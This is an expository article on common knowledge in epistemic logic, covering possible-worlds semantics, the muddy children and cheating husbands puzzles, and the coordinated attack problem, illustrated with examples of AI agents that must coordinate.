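# Common knowledge and what AI agents can assume about one another

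## Knowledge, mutual knowledge and common knowledge

A fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone in the group knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Suppose two AI agents, which are programs that act toward a goal and today usually run on a language model, maintain the same company's software. Both have read their operator's instruction to leave the billing module alone today. Agent 1 can conclude that it should leave the module alone, but it can't necessarily count on agent 2 to do the same, because it may have no evidence that agent 2 received the instruction. If a plan requires each agent to rely on the other, each also needs some evidence about what evidence the other has.

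A fact is mutual knowledge when everyone in a group knows it, even if they don't know that the others do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of a class in which every student privately knows that the instructor will be late, but each may think she is the only one who knows. Once a student says it aloud, the fact becomes common knowledge, although nobody has learned anything new about the instructor.

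David Hume wrote in 1740 that people who coordinate must know what to expect of one another. The sociologist Morris Friedell gave the first mathematical analysis of common knowledge in a 1967 technical report, published in 1969. In *Convention*, published the same year, the philosopher David Lewis argued that a convention such as stopping at a red light depends on common knowledge among drivers. In 1976 Robert Aumann restated the idea in set theory and used it to prove that two people with the same prior probabilities must assign an event the same probability if their current probabilities for it are common knowledge between them. Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses brought the idea into computer science with a 1984 conference paper, whose journal version is *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990).

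### Possible worlds and the operators

In the standard theory, an agent knows a fact when the fact holds in every possible world that the agent cannot tell apart from the actual one. A possible world is one complete way things could be. Jaakko Hintikka set out this approach in 1962, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019).

Suppose the operator always writes to agent 1 first and then, unless something interrupts, to agent 2. Three worlds are enough to describe the situation.

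| World | Is the module off limits? | Who has read the instruction? |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Yes | Agents 1 and 2 |
| One | Yes | Agent 1 only |
| None | No | Neither agent |

Agent 1 cannot tell Both from One, since its own inbox looks the same either way. Agent 2 cannot tell One from None, since it has received nothing in either. The actual world is Both. With φ for the fact that the module is off limits, the operators are these:

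- K₁φ: agent 1 knows φ (and K₂φ for agent 2).
- Eφ: everyone knows φ, which is mutual knowledge.
- Eᵏφ: "everyone knows that", repeated k times in front of φ. This is knowledge at depth k.
- Cφ: φ is common knowledge, so Eᵏφ holds for every k.
- Dφ: φ is distributed knowledge, meaning that the group would know it if its members pooled everything they know.

In the world Both, agent 2 considers only that world possible, and φ is true there. Agent 1 considers Both and One possible, and φ is true in each. So K₁φ and K₂φ hold, and therefore Eφ. But K₁K₂φ fails, because agent 1 cannot exclude One, where agent 2 has read nothing and cannot exclude None, where the module is open. Agent 2 does know that agent 1 knows φ, because the operator always writes to agent 1 first, but E²φ requires each agent to know that the other knows φ. So E²φ fails, and so does Cφ.

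Halpern and Moses give a test that doesn't require checking each level separately. A line joins two worlds whenever some agent in the group cannot tell them apart. Eᵏφ holds if φ is true in every world at most k lines from the actual one, and Cφ holds if φ is true in every world connected to the actual one by a chain of lines of any length. Here two lines lead from Both through One to None, so knowledge fails at depth two.

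A group has distributed knowledge of a fact if the fact is true in every possible world that no member can rule out. If agent 1 knows that last night's tests failed, and agent 2 knows that a failed test cancels the release, the pair has distributed knowledge that there will be no release, though neither agent knows it alone.

Common knowledge implies knowledge at every depth, each depth implies the one below it, and mutual knowledge implies distributed knowledge. Halpern and Moses note that these levels coincide when the knowledge of several processors rests on the contents of one common memory, because whatever any of them knows is then common knowledge. When each processor has its own memory and they communicate over a network, every level is strictly stronger than the one below, and for any two levels, the higher one makes some task possible that the lower one does not. Two AI agents that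 share a file are not in the common-memory case if each also keeps a private record and cannot tell whether the other has opened the file.

### Two definitions of common knowledge

The definition above is an endless conjunction:

Cφ = Eφ ∧ E²φ ∧ E³φ ∧ …

No finite agent can work through such a list. The alternative is to define common knowledge by an equation in which it appears on both sides:

Cφ ↔ E(φ ∧ Cφ)

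φ is common knowledge exactly when everyone knows both φ and that φ is common knowledge, or Cφ = E(φ ∧ Cφ). Although this definition refers to itself, it implies every level of mutual knowledge. Substituting the right-hand side for the inner Cφ gives E(φ ∧ E(φ ∧ Cφ)), which implies E²φ. Another substitution gives E³φ, and so on. Logicians call a solution of such an equation a fixed point. A contradiction is also a solution, because nobody can know a contradiction. Common knowledge is therefore defined as the greatest fixed point, which holds in every world where any other solution holds. Jon Barwise made this definition precise in 1988, and under the usual axioms for knowledge it is equivalent to the infinite conjunction of all the levels.

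The fixed point also helps show how finite agents could reach common knowledge. Under an induction rule stated by Halpern and Moses, if everyone knows both s and φ whenever some situation s holds, then φ is common knowledge whenever s holds (from s → E(s ∧ φ) infer s → Cφ). The usual way to bring about such a situation is a public announcement, a truthful statement that everyone hears and that everyone knows everyone hears. Lewis similarly looked for a state of affairs that gives everyone reason to believe that it holds, that everyone else has reason to believe it holds, and that φ is true. He also required the members of the group to know that they share standards of reasoning and background information. Otherwise one member could not infer what another would conclude from the same evidence.

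So the infinite list is not the real obstacle. *Common knowledge revisited* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1996) cites a result by Fischer and Immerman that common knowledge is equivalent to Eᵏφ for some sufficiently large k when each agent has only finitely many possible states, as every real machine does.

### The S5 axioms and logical omniscience

Being unable to tell worlds apart is an equivalence relation. An agent cannot tell a world from itself. If it cannot tell u from v, it cannot tell v from u, and if it also cannot tell v from w, it cannot tell u from w. K therefore obeys the set of laws that logicians call S5.

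| Law | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | What an agent knows is true. | Kφ → φ |
| Closure | An agent that knows φ, and knows that φ implies ψ, knows ψ. | (Kφ ∧ K(φ → ψ)) → Kψ |
| Positive introspection | An agent that knows φ knows that it knows φ. | Kφ → KKφ |
| Negative introspection | An agent that does not know φ knows that it does not. | ¬Kφ → K¬Kφ |
| Necessitation | An agent knows whatever is true in every world of the model. | From φ, infer Kφ |

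Common and distributed knowledge obey the same laws, but mutual knowledge violates one of them, positive introspection. In the billing example, Eφ holds but EEφ does not.

Philosophers dispute whether several of these laws hold for human knowledge. Hintikka rejected negative introspection, and Timothy Williamson has argued against positive introspection for knowledge that comes from slightly inexact observation. But the most common objection is to closure and necessitation, which together imply logical omniscience, meaning that an agent knows every logical consequence of what it knows. To derive this, suppose that an agent knows φ and that ψ follows logically from φ.

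1. Since ψ follows from φ, the statement φ → ψ is a theorem, true in every world.
2. By necessitation, the agent knows that φ → ψ.
3. By closure, the agent knows ψ.

An agent that has read the rules of chess would thus know whether White can force a win. This result holds even without the truth law or the introspection laws, because the derivation doesn't use them. Any logic that models knowledge with possible worlds in the standard way has the same consequence. It also applies to groups, so whatever follows from a commonly known fact is common knowledge too.

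Hintikka acknowledged in 1962 that a person who knows one thing may fail to see that it entails another. He later allowed the models to include "impossible" worlds, which contain a contradiction the agent has not detected. In the 1980s, Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern instead reinterpreted K so that an agent knows all the consequences *implicitly*, but knows *explicitly* only those it is also aware of. Their distinction suits AI agents fairly well, since it separates what follows from an agent's information from what the agent has worked out.

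### Knowledge and belief

Suppose the operator lifts the restriction at noon and agent 1 does not get the update. At one o'clock agent 1 still believes that the module is off limits, but it does not know this, because the belief is now false. The truth law separates knowledge from belief. The usual logic of belief, KD45, replaces this law with a weaker one, that an agent never believes a contradiction. It keeps closure, necessitation and both kinds of introspection, so its agents are also logically omniscient. Common p-belief is a further weakening that uses probabilities. Everyone believes a fact with probability at least p, everyone believes with probability at least p that everyone does, and so on.

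Common belief does not obey all the laws of individual belief, because people can be wrong about what others believe. Suppose agent 1 believes φ and mistakenly believes that φ is common belief, while agent 2 does not believe φ. Then φ is not common belief, but agent 1 does not believe this. The absence of common belief is therefore not itself common belief, so negative introspection fails for the group. This could not happen with knowledge, because agent 1 could not *know* something false about agent 2.

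Ågotnes (2025), in *Common Belief Revisited*, worked out which properties common belief keeps. It keeps consistency and positive introspection. It also satisfies C(Cφ → φ), where C now stands for common belief. This means the group commonly believes that whatever it commonly believes is true. One more axiom completes the list, but its form depends on the number of agents, and the version for two agents is not valid for three. This result settled an open problem. Lewis's own analysis was about belief, and he later regretted the term "common knowledge" because his account doesn't guarantee that what a group holds in common is true.

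### Knowledge ascribed from outside

Computer scientists apply the theory to machines without looking for beliefs inside them. In the framework of Fagin and colleagues, each agent is always in some local state, which encodes the information available to it. The local states of all the agents, together with the state of the environment, form a global state. A run is one possible history of global states over time, and a system is the set of all runs that could occur. An agent knows φ at a given moment if φ is true at every moment, in every run, at which the agent has the same local state.

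The natural choice of local state for an agent built on a language model is its context (the text the model takes as input to produce its next output) together with any notes or files that serve as its memory. The model's weights are fixed before the run begins. They correspond to what Halpern and Moses describe as information that processors are guaranteed to have because they are in the system.

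On this account, what an agent knows depends on which runs the analyst counts as possible, as well as on the text in front of the agent. Suppose that the operator's software always delivers an instruction to both agents at the same instant or to neither. The world One is then impossible, no chain of lines leads from Both to None, and the restriction on the billing module is common knowledge, even if each agent's context is word for word the same as before. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) uses this kind of reasoning to derive from a team's wiring diagram what a team of AI agents can know. Agents with no links between them may have a lot of distributed knowledge, but their mutual knowledge covers only what was in their common initial input. This limit holds only as long as the agents observe different things, because two unconnected agents that query the same price feed will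 both know the price.

Whether an agent can forget also depends on how we define its local state. If its software deletes the early part of a long conversation, and no note of it survives in memory, the agent no longer knows what was there. Halpern and Moses often use a more generous definition, basing an agent's knowledge on its complete history, everything it has received and sent. They do so because an agent that could not perform a task even with its complete history could not perform it at all. Impossibility results proved this way therefore apply to AI agents however well they reason.

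Predictions of success are less secure because, as Halpern and Moses stress, ascribed knowledge requires no awareness or computation. If line 4,000 of a log in an agent's context reports a disk failure, the agent "knows" of the failure, even if nothing it writes or does reflects that line. Halpern and Moses also describe a looser scheme, which assigns to each history a set of facts that the processor "believes". These beliefs may be false, and the processor need not believe everything that follows from them. Questioning a language model and recording its answers is closer to this looser scheme than to S5.

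### Miscoordination among AI agents

In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) identify miscoordination, conflict and collusion as the three main ways in which systems of several agents fail. Agents miscoordinate when they share a clear objective but cannot align their behaviour to achieve it. As an example, they fine-tuned one GPT-3.5 model on the American practice of yielding to the right for emergency vehicles and another on an Indian convention of yielding to the left. In simulated traffic, the fine-tuned models failed in 31 of 40 cases, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the extra training. The models are old, and training them on opposite rules made a clash very likely. The experiment still illustrates a convention without common knowledge fairly well, since each model followed a workable rule but had no assurance that the other followed the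 same one.

Hammond and colleagues expect the problem to ease as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about others. If agents share a goal and can communicate, one can announce its action and the rest can follow. Agents derived from the same base model may also find it easier to reason about one another, which recalls Lewis's condition about shared standards of reasoning. The problem is harder when agents must act in a split second or when communication takes too many resources.

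Many current systems make little explicit use of the theory. In a position paper, La Malfa and colleagues complain that developers of language-model agents borrow the vocabulary of multi-agent research but often don't explicitly model who knows what. *Epistemic-Probabilistic Model for Guarded Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2026) responds to this complaint with a design in which a language model suggests actions, a separate symbolic component keeps the authoritative record of what each agent knows, and a guard blocks any action whose conditions the record does not satisfy. The paper defines knowledge as probability one, so a model's high confidence does not count as knowledge. There is less evidence about how groups of language-model agents behave without such a component. In *Who Knows Who Knows?*, Song, Hu and colleagues (2026) observe that most studies test whether a single agent can infer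 another's belief, and that researchers know much less about how a group might form common knowledge. They propose to investigate this with a key-and-door task in which several agents must align their beliefs by talking to each other.

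## The three wise men and the muddy children

Logicians usually introduce common knowledge with two puzzles in which people work out a fact about themselves from other people's ignorance. In one, a king tests three wise men. He seats them in a circle, where they can see and hear one another, and tells them he will put a white or black spot on each man's forehead and at least one spot will be white. He then makes all three white. In the traditional story, he promises his favour to the first man who can name his own colour, and after a while the wisest announces that his spot is white.

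The AI pioneer John McCarthy objected, in *Formalisms for Reasoning About Knowledge* (1982), that this story, read literally, requires the men to reason about how fast their colleagues think. He preferred a version in which the king asks them in turn whether they know their colour. The first man answers no, the second answers no, and the third answers yes. The third man reasons as follows:

1. The first man would know his colour if he saw two black spots. He doesn't know it, so at least one of the other two men has a white spot.
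2. The second man has heard this answer. If he saw a black spot on the third man, he would know that his own was white. He doesn't know, so the third man's spot is white.

The third man doesn't need to see the other men's spots. *Reasoning about Knowledge* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1995) includes an exercise in which he is blind, and he can still name his colour as long as it is common knowledge that the other two can see. McCarthy called this version unfair because the third man has the advantage. He keeps that advantage however many times the king repeats the questions. After the first two men answer no, four combinations of spots remain possible. The third man's spot is white in all four, but the other two spots can each be either colour, so those two men will have to keep answering no.

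In McCarthy's fairer version, the king repeatedly asks all three men the question at once. They answer no twice and yes from then on. This is a special case of the muddy children puzzle, in which m children in a group have mud on their foreheads. Each child sees every forehead except its own. Their father tells them that at least one of them is muddy, and then repeatedly asks, "Do you know that you are muddy?" The children answer truthfully and at the same time. Everyone answers no for the first m − 1 rounds, and all the muddy children answer yes in round m. If the father instead asks, "Do you know *whether* you are muddy?", the clean children answer yes one round after the muddy ones.

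Nobody knows who invented the puzzle. Van Ditmarsch (2026), in *History of the Muddy Children Puzzle*, traces it to a footnote in an 1823 edition of Rabelais. The footnote is about a party game in which players with blackened faces each think the company is laughing at someone else. He found nothing similar between the 1830s and the 1930s. In Japan people call the puzzle Dirac's Riddle, after the physicist Paul Dirac, who visited in 1929. Maurice Kraitchik printed a version with three philosophers in 1942, and in 1953 the mathematician J. E. Littlewood extended it to any number of people. In these older versions only one person draws the conclusion, and van Ditmarsch wonders why the others, who are just as clever, don't draw it too. The father's repeated question removes this difficulty by giving all the children the same moments at which to act.

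### Removing worlds

A public announcement rules out every world in which it is false. McCarthy treated learning this way in *Formalization of Two Puzzles Involving Knowledge* (1987). After learning a fact, a person considers possible only those previously possible worlds in which the fact is true. When a group learns something together, everyone drops the same worlds, and everyone knows that the others have dropped them.

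In an example with three children, Anne and Bill are muddy and Cath is clean. This world is written 110, with one digit each for Anne, Bill and Cath, where 1 means muddy and 0 means clean. There are eight such worlds, and a child cannot tell two of them apart if they differ only in that child's own digit.

| Stage | Worlds that remain | What the children know in 110 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the father speaks | All eight | None knows about its own forehead |
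| After he says that at least one is muddy | Seven (000 goes) | None knows about its own forehead |
| After round 1, in which all answer no | 110, 101, 011, 111 | Anne and Bill know that they are muddy |
| After round 2, in which Anne and Bill answer yes | 110 | Cath also knows that she is clean |

The father's statement removes only 000, which all three children could already exclude, but it changes what they would do in other worlds. In 100, Anne would see two clean faces and answer yes in round 1. Bill would do the same in 010, and Cath in 001. Nobody answers yes, which rules out all three worlds. Anne could not tell 110 from 010, so once 010 is ruled out, she knows that she is muddy. Bill could not tell 110 from 100, so he knows too. Cath still cannot tell 110 from 111. In round 2 Anne and Bill answer yes. Among the remaining worlds, this happens only in 110, because in 101 Anne and Cath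 would answer yes, in 011 Bill and Cath would, and in 111 nobody would until round 3.

The children's answers in round 1 amount to an announcement that no child knows that it is muddy. The announcement is true when the children make it but becomes false immediately afterwards, because hearing it lets Anne and Bill work out that they are muddy.

Without the father's statement, the children would never work out whether their own foreheads are muddy. For each child, each of the eight worlds has a counterpart that differs only in that child's forehead. Every child therefore answers no in every world, so a round of noes eliminates no worlds and the next round starts from the same eight. Halpern and Moses prove that the same holds for any number of children and rounds.

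A more informative statement can also prevent some children from learning whether they are muddy. Suppose the father says, "Bill or Cath is muddy." This removes 000 and 100, one more world than his original statement removed. In 110, Bill now knows at once that he is muddy because he sees that Cath is clean. He would know this whether or not Anne was muddy, so his answer gives her no evidence about herself. In van Ditmarsch's analysis of the six remaining worlds, Anne never learns whether she is muddy. She learns from the weaker statement only because it makes Bill's answer depend on whether she is muddy.

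### The proof for any number of children

A clean child never answers yes, because nobody can know something false. So it is enough to prove that, if m children are muddy, all of them answer no before round m and yes in round m. The proof is by induction on m.

1. If m = 1, the muddy child sees no mud. The father has said that someone is muddy, so the child answers yes in round 1.
2. Suppose that the claim holds for m, and that m + 1 children are muddy. Each muddy child sees m muddy faces. It knows that the total is m if it is clean and m + 1 if it is muddy.
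3. If the total were m, then by assumption the children it sees would answer no until round m and then yes. Before the answers of round m, a muddy child has heard only what it would have heard if it were clean. So it answers no in each of the first m rounds.
4. Every muddy child is in this position, so everyone answers no in round m. This could not happen if the total were m. Each muddy child concludes that it is muddy and answers yes in round m + 1.

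*Asynchronous Muddy Children Puzzle* (Trufaș, Teodorescu and colleagues, 2023) describes how k silent rounds, in which everyone answers no, remove all the worlds with k or fewer muddy children. It is then common knowledge that at least k + 1 children are muddy.

The same argument applies when the father says that at least q children are muddy, where q is between 1 and m. His statement immediately removes the worlds that q − 1 silent rounds would otherwise have removed, so the muddy children answer yes in round m − q + 1. If five children are muddy and he says "at least three", they answer yes in round 3 instead of round 5. The formula does not extend to q = 0, because saying that at least zero children are muddy removes no worlds. The first step of the induction then fails, and nobody ever answers yes.

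A child doesn't have to reason about knowledge to behave correctly. It can count the muddy faces it sees and, if there are k of them and the first k rounds have been silent, answer yes in round k + 1. A very simple machine could follow this rule. It would succeed as long as the others followed the same rule, and in the external sense of knowledge, it would know that it was muddy.

### What the father adds

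When two or more children are muddy, every child can see mud before the father speaks. They all therefore know p, the fact that at least one child is muddy, so he may seem to tell them nothing new.

The father's announcement changes the depth of the children's knowledge. By the test from the previous section, Eᵏp holds if p is true in every world at most k lines from the actual one. The only world where p is false is the one in which everyone is clean. Reaching it from a world with m muddy children takes m lines, one for each forehead that has to change. So before the father speaks, the children know p to depth m − 1 but not to depth m. In 110, for example, Anne cannot exclude 010, and in 010 Bill sees no mud and cannot exclude 000. Anne and Bill both know p, but Anne doesn't know that Bill knows it. If Cath were muddy too, Anne would know that Bill could see mud on Cath, and Eᵏp would first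 fail at k = 3.

The father's statement removes the world where every child is clean, so p is true in all the remaining worlds and is common knowledge. Halpern and Moses point out that m muddy children need only depth m of knowledge of p, but depth m − 1 is not enough. Common knowledge is therefore more than any particular case requires. But the children don't know m in advance, and no fixed depth works for groups of every size.

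McCarthy reports that the philosopher David Kaplan objected, in a conversation in 1980, that the longer chains of "he knows that she knows" are psychologically meaningless. This is plausible for people, since few could follow a chain of forty. But as Fagin and colleagues point out, the children don't have to establish the levels one by one, because a public announcement gives them all the levels at once.

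The father's statement has to be public for this to work. If he took each child aside and the others didn't notice, his words would not help when more than one child was muddy. *Reasoning about Knowledge* describes a variant in which the father again speaks to each child alone, but every child has secretly hidden a microphone on each of the others. Each child then knows that all the others have heard him, but doesn't know that they know this about one another. This gives depth two, which is enough for two muddy children to succeed but not three, who need depth three.

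### What the solution assumes

The story mentions that the children are perceptive, intelligent and truthful. The solution needs quite a lot more than this:

- The father's statement is true, and every child hears it.
- The children share the same rounds. They answer simultaneously, each can tell which question an answer belongs to, and everyone has time to think before the next question.
- Each child sees all the others, and knows who can see whom. If Anne thinks that Bill may not be able to see her forehead, she cannot conclude anything from his no.
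- Nobody has any other source of information. McCarthy had to write this into his axioms as a separate condition. Suppose that Anne and Bill are muddy and Bill has secretly looked in a mirror. He answers yes in round 1, and Anne wrongly concludes that he saw only clean faces.
- Every child reasons without mistakes and answers truthfully.
- All of these conditions are common knowledge.

The last condition is slightly stronger than necessary. According to *Reasoning about Knowledge*, with m muddy children it must be true that "everyone knows that" the other conditions hold, with that phrase repeated m − 1 times. Even this is demanding. Suppose that Anne, Bill and Cath are all muddy, and Anne thinks that Bill may think that Cath didn't hear the father. Then Anne cannot answer yes in round 3, even if Cath did hear him, Bill knows that she did, and nothing else has gone wrong.

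Shared rounds are the easiest of these conditions to replace. Trufaș and colleagues let the children send messages at any time, as long as each message includes the sender's name, its current round number and whether it knows its own status. A child at round r knows that more than r children are muddy. Suppose again that Anne and Bill are muddy and Cath is clean. Anne sends a message that she is at round 0 and doesn't know her status. Whenever Bill receives it, he can infer that she sees a muddy face, which must be his own since Cath is clean, and he moves to round 1. The children don't need a common clock because the message gives Bill the information he would otherwise have got from a silent round. But a child can't learn anything from not receiving a message. The protocol also requires senders to tell the truth and report the same state to every child.

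### Late letters and disobedient wives

Moses, Dolev and Halpern (1986), in *Cheating husbands and other stories*, used a more violent version of the puzzle to study how the means of communication affects what a group can do. In the city of Mamajorca, every wife knows which of the other wives' husbands are unfaithful, but not whether her own is. Queen Henrietta I gathers all the wives and announces that at least one husband is unfaithful. She forbids them to discuss their own husbands and orders any wife who discovers that hers is unfaithful to shoot him at midnight that day. Thirty-nine nights pass without a shot, and shots are heard on the fortieth, which means there were forty unfaithful husbands.

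*Cheating Husbands Puzzles*, Bhattacharya's lecture slides on the paper, stresses that every silent night adds to what is common knowledge. A betrayed wife sees thirty-nine unfaithful husbands, so she knows from the start that no shots will come before night 39. Still, the first silent night makes it common knowledge that there are at least two unfaithful husbands, the second that there are at least three, and so on.

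A later queen, Henrietta II, replaces the meeting in the square with a separate letter to each wife. The wives know that all the letters will eventually arrive, but not when. Van Ditmarsch retells this with muddy children whose father gives each of them a private envelope. If only Anne is muddy, she opens her envelope, sees two clean faces and steps forward. If Anne and Bill are both muddy and all the envelopes arrive before the first round, nobody steps forward in round 1. Anne cannot conclude from this that Bill saw mud on her, because he would also have stayed put if she were clean and his envelope had not yet arrived. Bill has the same doubt about Anne, so the possibility of delay keeps everyone from ever stepping forward, even though no envelope was late. The possibility that messages are lost, as in the coordinated attack problem, is a further complication.

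Wives who allow for delay learn nothing from a night without a shot, but the outcome is worse if they overlook the delay. Suppose that there is one unfaithful husband and that his wife's letter arrives a day late, while all the other wives assume that every letter has arrived. They expect her to shoot him on the first night. When she doesn't, each of them infers that her own husband is also unfaithful, and on the second night they shoot all the faithful husbands in the city.

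Mistakes in the answers have similar effects. Van Ditmarsch gives two examples, in which the father asks whether the children know. If only Anne is muddy and she fails to step forward in round 1, Bill and Cath each conclude that they are muddy, and both step forward in round 2. If Anne and Bill are muddy and Anne wrongly steps forward in round 1, Bill concludes that he is clean. Only Cath has the information to detect the mistake and correct him, since she sees two muddy faces and knows that nobody could have known so early.

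Under Henrietta IV, some wives don't shoot their husbands even when they know they have been betrayed. Van Ditmarsch notes that the obedient wives can still succeed if it is common knowledge that at least one wife is obedient. The induction works only if she is one of the betrayed wives. If m husbands are unfaithful, at least one wife then shoots on night m, so a silent night m still proves that more than m are unfaithful. But if two husbands are unfaithful and each betrayed wife thinks that the other may be disobedient, neither can conclude anything from a silent first night.

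### Reasoners that are right most of the time

The same problem arises if everyone is honest and obedient but may fail to work out the answer. This assumption is more realistic for agents built on language models, which can solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next.

Suppose that Anne and Bill are the only children, that both are muddy, and that each reasons correctly with probability r. A child that reasons badly misses the conclusion and answers no. Anne sees that Bill is muddy and at first considers it equally likely that she is muddy or clean. Then Bill answers no in round 1. If Anne is muddy, he was certain to do so, because he sees mud on her. If she is clean, he should have answered yes, so he answers no only with probability 1 − r. By Bayes' rule, the probability that Anne should now assign to being muddy is

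½ ÷ (½ + ½(1 − r)) = 1/(2 − r).

For perfect reasoners r = 1, and the result is 1, as in the original puzzle. For r = 0.95 it is about 0.95, so Anne has strong evidence but isn't certain. If she and Bill answer yes only when they are certain, neither will ever do so, even if both have reasoned perfectly, because each has to allow for the other's mistakes. More rounds don't make her certain. If Bill makes a fresh attempt in each round, Anne's probability rises to 0.9975 after two silent rounds and keeps rising, but never reaches 1. If he repeats the same mistake every time, it stays at 0.95.

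The result also depends on the starting odds. If only one child in ten is usually muddy, Bill's "no" raises the probability that Anne is muddy to just 0.69.

An obvious remedy is to let the children answer yes when they are at least 90 per cent sure that they are muddy. Anne and Bill then succeed in round 2, but the children will occasionally answer falsely. When Bill alone is muddy, he will fail to realise it in 5 per cent of cases, and Anne, who is clean, will then say that she is muddy.

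The threshold also affects what the others can infer. Suppose there is a third muddy child, Cath, and a child who reasons badly does so in every round. With a threshold of 0.9, if Anne were clean, Bill and Cath would each answer yes in round 2 with probability 0.95. Both would fail to do so in only one case in 400, so after a silent round 2 Anne can be 99.75 per cent sure that she is muddy. With a threshold of 0.96, two muddy children would never answer yes, because their confidence would only reach 0.95. Anne should then expect a silent round 2 whether she is muddy or clean, and her probability of being muddy stays at one half. She therefore has to know how confident the others must be before they speak to interpret their silence.

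### Knowing the other agent's strategy

A strategy is a rule that determines what an agent does after any possible history of events. The puzzle's solution assumes that the children's strategy is to answer yes as soon as they know they are muddy, and that this is common knowledge. Otherwise the other children may learn nothing from a no. Suppose Anne thinks Bill may always answer no. To describe her uncertainty, each world must include Bill's strategy as well as the mud. His no in round 1 removes the world in which Anne is clean and Bill follows the usual rule, but not the one in which she is clean and he always answers no.

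Sierra Miranda and Studer (2025) study this kind of uncertainty in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies*. Earlier logics of strategic reasoning mostly assumed either that agents know nothing about one another's strategies or that all strategies are common knowledge. Their model allows for the cases in between by listing who is informed about whose strategy, with entries such as "a knows that b knows a's strategy". Negative introspection, one of the S5 laws, can fail in this model when strategies are not common knowledge, but it holds when every strategy is.

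One of Sierra Miranda and Studer's examples comes from Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. Player b holds a 1, which is playable now, and player c holds a 2, which becomes playable once the 1 is on the table. Player a could tell b about the 1, but telling c about the 2 gets both cards played with a single hint if b then works out that she must hold a 1. They show that b can infer this if she knows a's strategy, which is to give c the hint only when b has a 1. Otherwise, the hint leaves b uncertain. To rely on this move, a must also know that b knows the strategy.

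Sierra Miranda and Studer then prove that agreement can require common knowledge of a strategy. Two agents, a and b, start with the values 0 and 1 and must agree on one of them. They exchange their values over a reliable channel, so their starting values are common knowledge. Agent a then chooses the smaller value, 0, but doesn't announce its choice. Sierra Miranda and Studer count the agents as agreeing on 0 only if it is common knowledge that a has chosen it. They prove that it is common knowledge if and only if a's strategy of taking the smaller value is too.

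The proof goes up one level at a time:

- If b doesn't know a's strategy, b must allow for the possibility that a took the larger value. So b doesn't know that a chose 0.
- If b does know the strategy but a doesn't know that b knows it, a must allow for the case just described. So a doesn't know that b knows the choice.
- If a does know this but b doesn't know that a knows it, the argument applies again one level higher, and so on.

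If the chain of knowledge about the strategy breaks at some level, the chain of knowledge about the value breaks at the same level. Conversely, if the strategy is common knowledge, then a follows it and chooses 0 in every world that any chain of lines can reach, so the choice of 0 is also common knowledge.

The theorem applies only when a keeps its choice private, so it is narrower than the paper's summary, which describes common knowledge of strategies as necessary for solving the consensus problem. If a could announce the value publicly, the value would become common knowledge, and b would not need to know how a had chosen it. The theorem's definition of agreement is also stricter than many purposes require. Often two machines need only end up with the same value, even if neither knows that the other has it.

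The theorem applies to the muddy children because they don't announce what they see, so each has to infer what the others see from their answers. An AI agent is in a similar position when it treats a teammate's silence as agreement, or as a sign that the teammate has found no problem. The inference is sound if the team has a commonly known rule that any agent that finds a problem reports it by a certain time, and if it is also common knowledge that agents find the problems they look for and that their reports arrive. Without such a rule, the teammate may have found a problem and not reported it, or may still be working.

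## The coordinated attack problem

The muddy children succeed because they all hear their father at once. But machines on a network can only send messages, which may arrive late or not at all, and the coordinated attack problem shows how this limits what they can do. Jim Gray formalised the problem, also called the two generals' problem, in 1978. *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (Lehnherr and Rajsbaum, 2026) describes it as the first problem in distributed computing to be proved unsolvable.

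Two divisions of an army camp on two hills, with the enemy in the valley between them. They will win if they attack at the same time, but a division that attacks alone will lose. The generals have no plan, and neither will attack without being sure that the other will too. They can communicate only through a messenger, who needs an hour to cross the valley and may get lost or be captured. In the version told by Halpern and Moses, the messenger happens to get through every time that night, and the generals still can't attack.

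Two AI agents can face the same problem. Suppose agent 1 runs a shop's database and agent 2 runs the web interface that customers use. Both have to change to a new record format at the same moment, because orders go missing whenever the two formats differ. They have no schedule, and the channel between them can lose messages. They need a protocol, a rule for what to send and when to switch, that meets two conditions:

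- Whenever one agent switches, the other switches at the same moment.
- If no message ever arrives, neither agent switches.

A protocol under which nobody ever switches meets both conditions. No other protocol does.

### Why acknowledgements never suffice

Suppose agent 1 proposes to switch at midnight, and each agent then acknowledges every message it receives. Let φ be the fact that agent 1 has made this proposal.

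| Messages that have arrived | Depth of knowledge | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only agent 1 knows φ | Agent 2 doesn't know φ |
| The proposal | Eφ | Agent 1 doesn't know that agent 2 knows φ |
| The proposal and one acknowledgement | E²φ | Agent 2 doesn't know that agent 1 knows that agent 2 knows φ |
| The proposal and two acknowledgements | E³φ | Agent 1 doesn't know that the second acknowledgement arrived |

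Each message that arrives adds one level of knowledge. The sender of the latest message can't tell whether it arrived, so if k messages have arrived, a line leads to the world in which only k − 1 did. Another line leads from there to the world in which k − 2 did, and so on down to the world in which even the proposal was lost. In that world agent 2 can't rule out that agent 1 never proposed anything, so one more line leads to a world where φ is false. That world is k + 1 lines away, so the agents know φ to depth k, but φ is not common knowledge however large k becomes.

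Perhaps a cleverer protocol would do better than a string of acknowledgements. Halpern and Moses rule this out with a proof by induction on the number of messages that have arrived by the time of the switch:

1. If no message has arrived, neither agent switches. This is the second condition.
2. Suppose that the agents never switch after k or fewer arrivals, but that in some run they switch after k + 1.
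3. Consider the last message to arrive in that run. Its sender has received nothing since then that could tell it whether the message got through. It would therefore have switched at the same moment if the channel had lost this message.
4. By the first condition, the other agent would also have switched. The agents would then have switched after only k arrivals, which contradicts step 2.

The problem remains even with perfectly synchronised clocks. In the modern statement that Lehnherr and Rajsbaum use, machines exchange messages in shared rounds and decide after a fixed number of rounds. Each starts with a 0 or a 1, which can stand for "not ready" and "ready". All must decide 0 if any machine starts with 0, and all must decide 1 if they all start with 1 and every message arrives. They must also always make the same decision. No deterministic algorithm can guarantee all three requirements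 if the channel may lose any message.

### Simultaneous action requires common knowledge

In the muddy children puzzle, m muddy children needed knowledge of depth m, but no finite depth is enough for coordinated attack, because agents that are guaranteed to act together have common knowledge that they are doing so. Halpern and Moses prove this with their induction rule. Let s be the fact that both agents are switching now.

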